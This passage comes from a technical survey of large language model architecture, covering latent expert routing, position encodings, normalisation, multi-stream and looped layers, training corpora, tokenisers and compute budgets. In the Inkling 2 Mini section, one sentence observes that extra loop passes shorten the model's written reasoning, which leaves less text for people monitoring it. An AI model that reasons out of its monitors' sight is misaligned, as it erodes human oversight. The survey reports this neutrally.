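Small experts still have to handle vectors of the model's full width, and sending these vectors between GPUs takes time. Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, proposed compressing each token's vector before it reaches the experts:

y = W↑ (Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(W↓x))

The matrix W↓ reduces the vector's width, the experts process the narrower vector, and W↑ restores their combined output to full width. The router and any shared experts still use the original vector. If the narrower vector has a quarter of the original width, each expert needs a quarter of the parameters and each transfer carries a quarter of the data. The developer can then have four times as many experts, and use about four times as many per token, with roughly the same total parameters and data transfer.

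Nvidia's standard design used 6 of 128 experts per token. The latent version in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) uses 22 of 512 and compresses the vector from 4,096 numbers to 1,024. Four times six would be 24, and the two missing experts probably pay for the new matrices. Two latent experts hold 11 million parameters per layer, while W↓ and W↑ together hold 8.4 million. (The totals in *LatentMoE* show that experts in Nvidia's larger test models have only two matrices each, so these models do without a gate.)

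Elango and colleagues trained three models with about 95 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The smaller latent version has as many experts as the larger one but uses fewer per token.

| | Standard experts | Latent, same computation | Latent, fewer active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 94.4B | 94.8B | 94.8B |
| Active parameters | 8.47B | 8.44B | 5.62B |
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
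| MMLU | 59.0 | 62.2 | 61.1 |
| Programming | 40.3 | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 64.4 | 64.9 | 63.6 |

The gains are large on the two knowledge tests and small on programming and mathematics. Nvidia used settings tuned for the standard model in every case, so the comparison should not favour the latent ones. But on two H100 processors, a similar latent model generated 12 per cent fewer tokens per second than the standard one when serving a single user, and 6 per cent fewer when serving 128.

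Other developers soon followed. Muse Spark Open halves the vector from 8,192 numbers to 4,096, and Marin halves it from 6,144 to 3,072. Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 gives a latent width of 3,584, half the full width, and an inner width of 3,072 per expert. Each routed expert therefore has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 33 million parameters, and the 896 experts in each of 92 layers have 2.72 trillion in total, nearly the whole model. Without compression, the same experts would have 5.4 trillion.

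### What scaling experiments found

Measuring the benefit of extra experts requires holding the computation per token constant while the total number of parameters grows. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* includes such a test with Switch Transformer, an early Google design that sends each token to one expert. The model had 1.1 billion parameters but needed only about 6 per cent more computation than a dense model with 223 million. Its loss was 1.775, against 1.865 for the dense model, a bigger improvement than the gate alone brought. However, it trained 13 per cent more slowly and did no better on a set of factual questions than the dense model with SwiGLU (24.9 against 25.1).

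Moonshot ran a more systematic series of experiments before it trained Kimi K2. Every model used eight routed experts per token, and only the number available varied. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that reaching a validation loss of 1.5 took 1.69 times as much computation with 64 experts as with 384, 1.39 times as much with 128, and 1.15 times as much with 256. Each doubling of the number of experts saved a little over a sixth of the training computation but nearly doubled the memory the experts take up. Moonshot stopped at 384 because a sparser model would have further complicated its infrastructure.

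The two latent models in Nvidia's test have the same total size, so comparing them shows the effect of active size. Cutting the active parameters by a third lowered scores by 1.1 points on MMLU and 1.3 in mathematics. In a second pair, hybrids with Mamba layers that Nvidia trained on a trillion tokens, scores fell by 0.8 points on MMLU and 3.2 in mathematics. These results fit the idea that a model's total size mostly determines how much knowledge it stores, while reasoning depends more on the computation spent on each token, but two pairs of models are too few to establish this.

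Moonshot also claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. In its technical report, Moonshot attributes this gain jointly to the experts, the new attention, the changed connections between layers, and better training and data, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the experts alone contribute.

### What the design costs

A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its experts in memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters per token, but Raschka found that a quantised version still takes 51 gigabytes of RAM. Because of this memory requirement, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) argues that developers should measure accuracy per parameter as well as accuracy per unit of computation.

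For a single user, the hardware has to read only the chosen experts for each new token. This advantage shrinks when a server handles many users at once, because their tokens go to different experts. If DeepSeek-V3's router spread tokens at random, a batch of 100 tokens would use 96 per cent of the experts in a layer. The server would have to read almost all the weights, and each expert would process only about three tokens.

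GPUs work efficiently only when they can use each weight many times after reading it. For Qwen3-235B, which uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, Elango and colleagues calculate that an expert must process at least 1,418 tokens at a time before computation rather than memory limits speed on Nvidia's GB200 processors. That requires a batch of about 22,700 tokens. During generation, each conversation normally contributes one token per step, so the operator would need about that many conversations running at once.

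With batches of that size, communication becomes the bottleneck. If the experts are spread over 64 GPUs, moving the vectors to the right GPU and back would take about nine times as long as the experts' calculations. The real imbalance is smaller, because this estimate leaves out attention and assumes that the processors run at peak speed, which they rarely do.

DeepSeek served V3 on units of at least 32 GPUs for processing prompts and at least 320 for generating text. In the 320-GPU unit, 256 GPUs each held one routed expert per layer, and the other 64 held the shared expert and duplicates of the busiest experts. Moonshot's software for K3 also copies busy experts to other GPUs, but plans the copies while the model is running. A laboratory can run the same weights on fewer machines, though it will serve fewer users for the same money.

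Mixture-of-experts models are also harder to fine-tune. When DeepSeek-V3 is fine-tuned on a million tokens, each routed expert receives an average of only 31,250, and new material may upset the balance between experts that pretraining established. Li lists keeping the router stable during post-training as another unsolved problem.

### Why developers still release dense models

A mixture of experts is usually the better choice on a server with plenty of memory and thousands of users. Memory is scarcer than computing power on a phone or a single graphics card, and a dense model makes fuller use of it because every token uses all the model's weights. Alibaba released the dense Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026, even though its flagship models had been mixtures of experts for more than a year.

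*K2-Horizon* (2026) presents four dense models, with 0.9, 3.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two mixtures of experts, one with 36 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are used for each token, and one with 375 billion, of which 23 billion are used. The 0.9B model is for phones with little memory. The 32B dense model and the 36B mixture take up nearly the same space, but the dense model uses eight times as many parameters for each token.

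Dense models are also easier to adapt, since they have no router for fine-tuning to disrupt and every training example uses every weight. Raschka's gallery includes a version of Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned by Nous Research, which appeared less than three months after the original. It also includes an adapter that tunes the previous model, Qwen3.6-27B, for coding and tool use.

Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model, needs less memory than Alibaba's Qwen3.6 mixture (35B total parameters, 3B active) but generates text more slowly. At 4 bits per weight, the dense model takes up 13.5 gigabytes and the mixture 17.5, so a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold only the dense model. A card that reads a terabyte per second could generate at most 74 tokens per second with the dense model, but more than 600 with the mixture if it has enough memory to hold it.

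## Position, normalisation and the path between layers

The parts of a layer outside attention and the feed-forward network have few or no parameters, but they affect whether a long training run succeeds and how long a text the model can handle. BLOOM, LLaMA and GLM-130B each combined these parts differently. All three used residual addition, but developers have recently begun to change that too.

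### Word order

An attention score compares the contents of two tokens, not their positions. Without a position encoding, the full stop in "dog bites man." would receive the same information in the first layer as the full stop in "man bites dog.", because both sentences produce the same keys and values.

A decoder has some indirect information about word order because its tokens cannot attend to later ones. "Dog" has no words before it in "dog bites man" and two in "man bites dog", and later layers can use that difference. Early developers did not rely on this. GPT-3 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, while BLOOM, LLaMA and GLM-130B include position in the attention calculation of every layer.

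BLOOM's method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between two tokens:

score = q · k / √dₖ − m × distance, with m = 2^(−8i/n) for head i of n

BLOOM has 112 heads per layer, and the slope m runs from 0.95 in the first head to 0.004 in the last. In the earlier example, "shelf" had scores of 2 for "books", 1 for itself and 0 for the other three words, which gave "books" a weight of 0.56. "Books" is three tokens before "shelf", so in head 56, where the slope is 1/16, its score drops by 0.19 and its weight falls only slightly, to 0.54. In head 1, its score drops by 2.86 and its weight falls to 0.11, while the weight on "shelf" itself rises to 0.73. Heads with steeper slopes therefore attend mostly to nearby words, while those with gentler slopes can attend to more distant ones.

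Rotary embeddings, used in LLaMA and GLM-130B, rotate the queries and keys instead. The program splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose one pair rotates by 20 degrees per token, and the query of "shelf" and the key of "books" are both (1, 0) in this pair, so that unrotated they contribute 1 to the score. "Books" is the second token and rotates by 40 degrees, while "shelf" is the fifth and rotates by 100, so the arrows are 60 degrees apart and contribute cos 60° = 0.5. If the sentence came a hundred tokens later, both arrows would rotate by another 2,000 degrees and would still be 60 degrees apart. The score therefore depends on the distance between the tokens, not on their absolute positions.

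The pairs turn at different speeds. With the usual settings and heads of width 128, the fastest of the 64 pairs turns 57 degrees per token, and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a full circle.

### Why most families chose rotary embeddings

ALiBi performed better in BigScience's small-scale tests, even on texts no longer than those in training, while rotary embeddings performed better in the GLM team's. Touvron and colleagues report no comparison for LLaMA. With so little evidence either way, many later developers probably adopted rotary embeddings along with the rest of LLaMA's design.

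Long texts are a better reason to prefer rotary embeddings to ALiBi. ALiBi was designed to let a model work on longer texts than it had seen in training, and its formula applies at any distance. But even the BLOOM head with the smallest distance penalty subtracts 8 from the score of a token 2,048 places back, which gives it about 3,000 times less weight than an equally good match in the adjacent position. At 131,072 tokens the penalty is 512, and the token has almost no weight. With rotary embeddings, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions has turned by only 14 degrees after 2,048 tokens and keeps 97 per cent of its contribution to the score, so a head can still find a distant fact.

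Rotary embeddings have their own problem with long texts, because the slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training. The simplest solution is to divide all positions by a constant. Dividing by four, for example, lets a model trained on 2,048 tokens process 8,192 while keeping every angle within the range seen in training. However, the fastest pair then turns by only 14 degrees per token, which blurs the order of neighbouring words. YaRN, the method behind Qwen's million-token option, slows the slow pairs and leaves the fast ones unchanged. Meta instead slowed the rotation before training, by raising the constant that sets the speeds from 10,000 in LLaMA to 500,000 in Llama 3.

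These methods let a developer do most of the pretraining on short texts, which takes less compute, and extend the context window afterwards. Rotary embeddings also work with fast attention software unchanged, because the rotation happens before attention. ALiBi has to change every score inside the attention calculation.

### Layers without a position signal

Many recent models omit the position signal from some layers, an arrangement known as NoPE. The following counts come mostly from Raschka's gallery.

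| Model | Layers with a position signal | Attention layers without one |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | All 70 (ALiBi) | None |
| LLaMA-65B | All 80 (rotary) | None |
| GLM-130B | All 70 (rotary) | None |
| Muse Spark Open | 46 sliding-window layers (rotary) | 16 global |
| Marin | 36 sliding-window layers (rotary, on half of each head) | 12 global |
| Mistral Large 4 | 54 (LeRoPE, a rotary variant) | 18 |
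| Kimi K3 | None | 24, beside 69 linear layers |
| Nemotron 550B | None | 12, beside 48 Mamba-2 layers |
| Inkling 975B | All 66 (learned bias) | None |

In Muse and Marin, the sliding-window layers record the order of nearby words, and the global layers can then search the whole text by content. Distances in a sliding-window layer never exceed the window, so longer texts introduce no new rotation angles and the position encoding needs no rescaling. Kimi K3 and Nemotron get word order from their linear layers, which process tokens in sequence and let older contents fade.

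Gemma 4 rotates only some of the pairs in its global layers. A long window does not require NoPE. Raschka's gallery includes a dense 33-billion-parameter model from October 2026 with rotary embeddings in all 52 layers and a window of 524,288 tokens. These models differ in so many other ways that their scores are weak evidence about the position method.

Like ALiBi, Inkling adds a bias to each attention score based on the distance between the tokens, but it learns the bias in training instead of using a fixed formula. Raschka lists the learned bias and the short convolutions in every layer among the design's less common features. A short convolution mixes a token's vector with those of the few tokens just before it, so it also carries local word order. Thinking Machines Lab kept the learned bias in Inkling 2 Mini.

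### Normalisation

Every layer adds something to a token's vector, so the numbers tend to grow on the way through the stack. If they grow too much, training becomes unstable and the loss jumps or never recovers. Normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size:

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊗ (x − μ) / σ + b

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊗ x / √(mean of x²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and g and b are learned. With g = 1 and b = 0, LayerNorm turns (2, 4, 6, 8) into (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), while RMSNorm gives (0.37, 0.73, 1.10, 1.46). RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so it needs slightly less computation. LLaMA and most later families use it.

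The place of the normalisation matters as well. With F standing for attention or the feed-forward network, the two arrangements are

BLOOM and LLaMA: x + F(Norm(x))

GLM-130B: LayerNorm(αx + F(x)), with α = √(2 × number of layers)

The original transformer normalised the vector after each addition. Touvron and colleagues moved this step to the input of each part to make training more stable. The vector itself then passes through the addition unchanged, so the error signal has a clear path back to the early layers. GLM-130B's version, DeepNorm, also normalises after the addition, but first multiplies the vector by 11.8, which limits how much each of the 70 layers changes it. Its developers had tried normalising before each part, after it, and on both sides, but none of these kept their test runs stable.

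Both teams also had trouble with the embedding layer. BigScience added a LayerNorm directly after it because doing so had made a preliminary 104-billion-parameter model much more stable. In smaller tests, the added LayerNorm worsened results when prompts contained no examples, but BigScience kept it as a precaution. The GLM team found that sudden jumps in the embedding layer's gradient preceded its failed training runs, so it scaled that gradient down to a tenth.

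BLOOM's extra LayerNorm may have been unnecessary. The preliminary model used float16, a 16-bit number format that cannot hold values above 65,504, whereas the final run used bfloat16, which covers the same range as 32-bit numbers at lower precision. BigScience credits bfloat16 with solving the instability, and the final run had only one jump in the loss, from which it recovered quickly. Because the final run used both bfloat16 and the extra LayerNorm, it is unclear from that run which mattered more. GLM-130B was trained in float16 throughout.

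Later developers adopted QK-Norm to limit attention scores. If a query and a key both grow long, their dot product can become so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token and the head stops learning. QK-Norm prevents this by normalising every query and key before computing their dot product. In a head of width 128, each then has a length of √128, so the scaled score cannot exceed 128 / √128 ≈ 11.3 unless a learned factor raises it. Qwen3, MiniMax M3, Gemma 4 and Inkling all use QK-Norm. Muse uses a version without learned factors, so the limit always holds.

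QK-Norm is awkward to use with MLA, which avoids computing the full keys during generation. For Kimi K2, Moonshot instead checked the largest attention score in each head after every training step and scaled down the head's query and key weights if that score exceeded 100. The company reports no jumps in the loss over 15.5 trillion training tokens.

Normalising before and after each part of a layer, which had failed for GLM-130B, is also in use again. Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Domyn Edge all do it. Better number formats and QK-Norm probably help it work now, though nobody has tested this by retraining GLM-130B with them.

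### Several residual streams

Residual addition gives every layer's contribution the same weight. After 80 layers, the vector is the sum of the original embedding and 160 contributions, two from each layer, and a late layer cannot directly pick out what an early one added.

DeepSeek V4 widens the path. Each token has four vectors, or streams, and attention and the feed-forward network handle them as follows.

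1. The network forms a weighted sum of the four streams and uses it as the input.
2. A 4 × 4 matrix mixes the streams with one another.
3. The network adds the output to each stream with a separate weight.

Attention and the experts still process one vector per token, so the extra streams add little computation, but they require moving more data through memory.

Mixing the streams repeatedly can make them grow too large. If each step enlarged them by 10 per cent, the 122 steps in V4's 61 layers would enlarge them by a factor of more than 100,000. DeepSeek therefore requires the entries of each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to one, so that mixing can only average the streams. The method is called manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) after this restriction.

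DeepSeek tested the idea on models with 27 billion parameters. Four restricted streams raised the score on BBH from 43.8 to 51.0 and on MMLU from 59.0 to 63.4, and training took 6.7 per cent longer. Without the restriction the scores were 48.9 and 63.0, so most of the gain came from having several streams, and the restriction mainly improved stability.

Other Chinese developers adopted the design within months. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes four streams like DeepSeek's in Zhipu's 320-billion-parameter model, and his gallery also lists them in Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash. Tencent's Hy4 uses a variant. Their adoption of the method suggests that it works outside DeepSeek, although these companies made many other changes at the same time.

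### Attention over earlier layers

Moonshot's attention residuals keep a single vector, but each layer's input is a weighted average of the outputs of preceding layers. The layer sets the weights by comparing a learned query with those outputs. This is the same calculation as ordinary attention, applied across the layers for one token instead of across the tokens in one layer.

Storing every layer's output so that attention can weight them individually would take too much memory in a large training run. Kimi K3 therefore divides its 93 layers into eight groups of about twelve. Layers within a group add up their outputs as usual, and attention weights the group totals. If the eight totals are equally large, plain addition gives each 12.5% of the influence, while attention could give the third 60% and each of the others very little.

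Moonshot found that a model with grouped attention residuals reached the same loss as an ordinary one trained with 1.25 times the computation. This figure, like DeepSeek's, comes from the developer itself. A 594-billion-parameter model from November 2026, apparently Inkling 2 Small, also has eight such groups, each with six layers.

### Running the same layers again

GLM-5.4 and Inkling 2 Mini change the path more drastically by sending each token through some of their layers more than once. Raschka traces these looped transformers to the Universal Transformer of 2018 and counts their effective depth as

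layers before the loop + layers in the loop × passes + layers after the loop

Inkling 2 Mini has 24 distinct layers and runs the middle 12 three times, for a total of 6 + 12 × 3 + 6 = 48 layer passes. Nanbeige 4.2, a 4-billion-parameter model from July 2026, runs its entire stack of 22 layers twice. Its developers found that further passes brought little benefit and slowed training.

A loop does not by itself reduce the KV cache, because each pass produces new keys and values. Raschka's figure of 192 KiB per token for Inkling 2 Mini corresponds to 48 layers rather than 24. The loop also slows generation, because the hardware must read the repeated weights again on each pass. At 16 bits per weight and 614 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, Inkling 2 Mini could generate at most 57 tokens per second, compared with about 90 if it read each active weight only once. It would still be faster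 than the dense Qwen3.8-27B, which could generate at most 11.

Looped models are also hard to train. Together AI, a cloud computing company, found that the best use of a training budget increases the number of passes and the amount of data together. According to Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, Zhipu acknowledges that looped models trained from scratch have tended to fall behind ordinary ones with the same budget. The company therefore converted the finished GLM-5 base model by training it further, which required three changes:

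- When the second pass simply overwrote the vectors, their numbers grew and the later layers received inputs unlike any in their training. Zhipu added a gate that sets, for each token and pass, how much of the update to keep.
- The second pass reuses the cache entries from the first and adds only a window of 128 tokens, so the cache that grows with the text stays the same size.
- The second pass also reuses the first pass's selection of tokens for sparse attention. Zhipu found that selecting again made almost no difference.

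Zhipu compared looped and unlooped models with 30 billion parameters each. The looped one took about 10 per cent more training computation.

| Test | Unlooped | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 19.17 | 30.42 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.58 | 56.26 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.33 | 47.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | 71.65 | 75.05 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20 | 53.47 |

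The looped model also wrote answers 2 to 15 per cent shorter. A tenth more computation would not normally produce gains of this size, so the loop itself probably helped. The biggest gain, 11 points on AIME25, is less reliable than it looks because it amounts to between three and four of the test's 30 problems. Zhipu says it also validated the loop at 750 billion parameters, but it has published numbers only for the 30-billion model. Maier notes that the announcement contained no benchmark table for GLM-5.4, so only the company's claim supports the comparison with models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

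Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a research version of the model that can run with different numbers of passes. More passes raised its scores on long-text tests but not on tests of factual knowledge, which fits the view that stored knowledge depends mainly on the number of parameters. Without writing out any reasoning, the model could handle tasks that take a person 16 seconds when it used one pass, and tasks that take 37 seconds when it used three. With more passes, its written reasoning became shorter but stayed legible, which leaves less text for people who monitor the model by reading it. However, the single-pass results come from a model trained to use several passes, and an ordinary model of the same size might do better.

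Artificial Analysis' independent evaluation, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), gives Inkling 2 Mini the same overall score as Qwen3.8-27B, with a fifth of the active parameters even when they are counted again for each pass through the loop. Inkling 2 Mini wrote 38 per cent more tokens per task than Qwen, but Artificial Analysis estimates that it needed about 2.8 times less computation. Thinking Machines Lab says that looping lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. The comparison with Qwen neither confirms nor refutes this, because the two models also differ in their experts, attention and training data. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical model without looping could isolate its effect.

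## Training data, vocabulary and compute

Llama 3 has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes Llama 3's better results mainly to better and more varied data and a larger training run. The largest Llama 3 model was trained with almost 50 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model. Data and compute can therefore matter more than architecture, but developers usually disclose much less about their data than about their architecture.

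### The first three corpora

BigScience named its corpus ROOTS. It combines 498 datasets into 1.61 terabytes of text in the 46 natural and 13 programming languages that BLOOM covers. English makes up 30 per cent of the bytes, Simplified Chinese 16, French 13, and Spanish and program code 11 each. The remaining languages share 19 per cent very unevenly. Yoruba has 90 megabytes, and Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, less than a short novel. (Shares of bytes are not shares of words, since a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter one.)

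The project's members picked most of the sources themselves. OSCAR, a multilingual extract of the public web archive Common Crawl, supplied 38 per cent of the text. Fluent speakers set the filters for each language. Le Scao and colleagues were wary of cruder methods because a block list meant to remove pornography from an earlier corpus had also removed LGBTQ+ text and African American English.

ROOTS contains about 341 billion tokens. While BLOOM was training, new research suggested that large models needed more data, so BigScience trained the largest BLOOM model on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text, for a total of 366 billion.

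LLaMA's two smaller models had 1.0 trillion tokens of training and the two larger ones 1.4 trillion, from seven sources:

| Source | Size on disk | Share of training tokens | Passes in the 1.4-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, English pages | 3.3 TB | 67.0% | 1.10 |
| C4, another set of web pages | 783 GB | 15.0% | 1.06 |
| GitHub (program code) | 328 GB | 4.5% | 0.64 |
| Wikipedia | 83 GB | 4.5% | 2.45 |
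| Books | 85 GB | 4.5% | 2.23 |
| Scientific papers | 92 GB | 2.5% | 1.06 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 78 GB | 2.0% | 1.03 |

Web pages thus make up 82 per cent of the training data. Meta gave extra weight to Wikipedia and books by training on them more than twice, and it used less than two-thirds of the code. Touvron and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise pages like those Wikipedia cites, and discarded the other crawled pages. The Wikipedia text covers 20 languages, all in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, so Meta chose none of the seven sources to supply Chinese, Arabic or Hindi.

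GLM-130B was trained on 400 billion tokens, about half English and half Chinese. The English comes from the Pile, a public collection, and the Chinese from WudaoCorpora and 250 gigabytes of forums, encyclopedias and question-and-answer pages that the team collected. Zeng and colleagues had the computing cluster for only 60 days and tried to train on as many tokens as possible in that time. Its successors ChatGLM-6B and GLM-4 were trained on about one trillion and ten trillion tokens respectively, still mostly in Chinese and English.

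### Corpora of tens of trillions of tokens

| Model | Training tokens | Published description of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | About 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% multilingual |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | Mostly English and Chinese |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 119 languages and dialects; code, science, reasoning tasks, books, synthetic data |
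| GLM-5 | 28.5 trillion | Web pages, code, mathematics and science, long documents, software projects, synthetic data |

Alibaba doubled its training corpus between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it extracted part of the new text from PDF-like documents using one of its own vision models. Alibaba also labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety to choose the training mix more precisely.

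Filtering can make a corpus smaller but more useful for training. Meta deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. This removed menus and cookie warnings, along with some good text that many sites had copied, but the resulting models still improved. Meta then used Llama 2 to label whether sample pages met the company's quality requirements, and trained a smaller model on those labels to score the rest.

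In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu describes a training run in stages. The first 27 trillion tokens are general text, with an early emphasis on code and reasoning. The next trillion are in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, followed by 500 billion in texts of up to 128,000 and 50 billion in texts of up to about 200,000. These later stages include about 10 million pairs of a reported software problem and the code change proposed to fix it. Zhipu tries to keep AI-generated text out of its mathematics and science documents, but in the later stages it adds synthetic records of agents at work.

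Zeng and colleagues wrote in their ChatGLM report that, after four generations of models, they had found no fundamental principle for collecting, cleaning and selecting training data.

### How a tokeniser gets its vocabulary

Most families build their vocabularies with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair into a new token. In a text that contains "book" five times, "books" three times, "look" four times and "cool" twice, the first merge produces "oo", which appears 14 times.

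1. The most common pair is "o" and "o", with 14 occurrences, so the program adds "oo" to the vocabulary.
2. Now "oo" and "k" occur together 12 times, so it adds "ook".
3. Next come "b" and "ook", with eight occurrences, which gives "book".

If the program stops there, "books" takes two tokens ("book" and "s") and so does "look" ("l" and "ook"). A real tokeniser makes tens or hundreds of thousands of such merges. BLOOM's tokeniser starts from the 256 possible bytes, so it can represent any text, including scripts that were absent from its training data.

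The merges favour the most common text in the sample, so a language with little text there gets few merges and its words break into many pieces. LLaMA's 32,000-entry vocabulary was enough for a mostly English corpus, but BLOOM covers 46 languages. BigScience chose 250,000 entries for BLOOM, aiming for at most 10 per cent more tokens per word in each language than a tokeniser made for that language alone would use.

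| Language | Tokens per word, single-language tokeniser | Tokens per word, BLOOM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.30 | 1.17 | −10% |
| English | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0% |
| Spanish | 1.12 | 1.16 | +4% |
| Chinese | 1.50 | 1.58 | +5% |
| Hindi | 1.07 | 1.18 | +10% |
| Arabic | 1.16 | 1.34 | +16% |

BLOOM missed the target for Arabic. Le Scao and colleagues report 13 per cent, apparently because they divide the difference by BLOOM's figure. Extra tokens make a text slower and more expensive to process, and they take up more of the context window. At these rates, BLOOM's 2,048-token context window holds about 1,780 English words but only about 1,530 Arabic words.

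A large vocabulary requires a large embedding matrix. The largest BLOOM model has 3.6 billion embedding parameters, which take up 7.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. With LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 entries, it would have only 0.46 billion. The difference hardly matters in a model of that size, but in the smallest BLOOM, a vocabulary of 32,000 would have cut the matrix from 257 million parameters, nearly half the model, to 33 million.

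Most later developers chose a vocabulary size in between. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 entries and GLM-4's has 150,000, and both extend a vocabulary from tiktoken, OpenAI's tokeniser software. Llama 3's tokeniser averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. At these rates, Llama 3's 15.6 trillion training tokens would hold as much English text as 19.4 trillion Llama 2 tokens, so token counts from different families are only roughly comparable.

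### How much computation training takes

When a network processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which brings the total to six operations per parameter and token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule leaves out the comparison of queries with keys, which is a small part of the work when texts are short. For a mixture of experts, *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters. The rule gives

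- BLOOM: 6 × 176.2 billion × 366 billion = 3.9 × 10²³ operations
- LLaMA-65B: 6 × 65.2 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.5 × 10²³ operations

LLaMA-65B and BLOOM each took slightly more than a million A100 hours to train, although LLaMA-65B required 40 per cent more computation. Meta's processors averaged about 147 trillion operations per second each and BigScience's about 99 trillion, out of a theoretical maximum of 312 trillion. BigScience's processors reached 156 trillion in their fastest configuration, so interruptions and other overheads probably account for much of the gap between the two averages.

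| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175B | 0.3T | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| BLOOM | 176B | 0.366T | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.1 |
| GLM-130B | 130B | 0.4T | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7B | 1.0T | 4.0 × 10²² | 149 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2B | 1.4T | 5.5 × 10²³ | 21 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9B | 10T | 5.4 × 10²³ | 1,100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 39 |
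| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B / 37B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 22 (400 per active parameter) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 36T | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4,500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 36T | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| GLM-5 | 744B / 40B | 28.5T | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 38 (710 per active parameter) |

Training GLM-5 took about as much computation as training the dense Qwen3-32B, even though GLM-5 has 23 times as many parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, also dense, took more than five times as much as either.

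### The compute-optimal rule and why developers ignore it

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. DeepMind found in 2022 that the large models of the time had been trained on far too little text, and that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens. Its successor, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, using almost the same amount of computation. When given 64 examples, Chinchilla scored 64.6 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and Gopher scored 57.2 per cent.

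With D = 20N tokens for N parameters, the compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so the best size for a budget C is

N = √(C / 120)

The optimal model for BLOOM's compute budget would have had 57 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, a third of BLOOM's actual size and three times its data. To train on that many tokens, BigScience would have needed a much bigger corpus or several passes through ROOTS. LLaMA-65B is very close to the optimal size for its budget, 68 billion parameters.

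The best ratio of training tokens to parameters can differ from 20. For Llama 3, Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at a range of fixed compute budgets, fitted a curve through the losses at each budget, and took the lowest point as the best balance between parameters and tokens. It then extended the trend to a budget 3,800 times larger than the biggest test and arrived at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Such a long extrapolation is fragile. Meta's published formula, 0.29 × C^0.53, where C is the compute budget, gives only 10.5 trillion tokens, because a tiny change in the exponent makes a large difference at this scale. However, the curves flatten as budgets grow, so a moderate error in the balance has little effect on the loss.

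It is also unclear whether the rule should count all the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model or only the active ones. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) multiplies DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion total parameters by 20 and gets 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used. Counting only the 37 billion active parameters gives 0.74 trillion, a twentieth of what DeepSeek used. The rule came from dense models, for which the two counts are the same, so the close match may be a coincidence.

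Developers of small models exceed 20 tokens per parameter on any count because, as Touvron and colleagues pointed out in 2023, the rule minimises training compute but does not account for the compute needed to run the model. GLM-4-9B and LLaMA-65B took almost the same compute to train. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 18 billion for GLM-4-9B and 130 billion for LLaMA-65B. After generating ten trillion tokens, LLaMA-65B would have used 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations on top of its training, more than twice its training compute. GLM-4-9B would have used 1.8 × 10²³, a third of its training compute. GLM-4-9B also scores higher on MMLU, although better data and post-training surely contributed to that.

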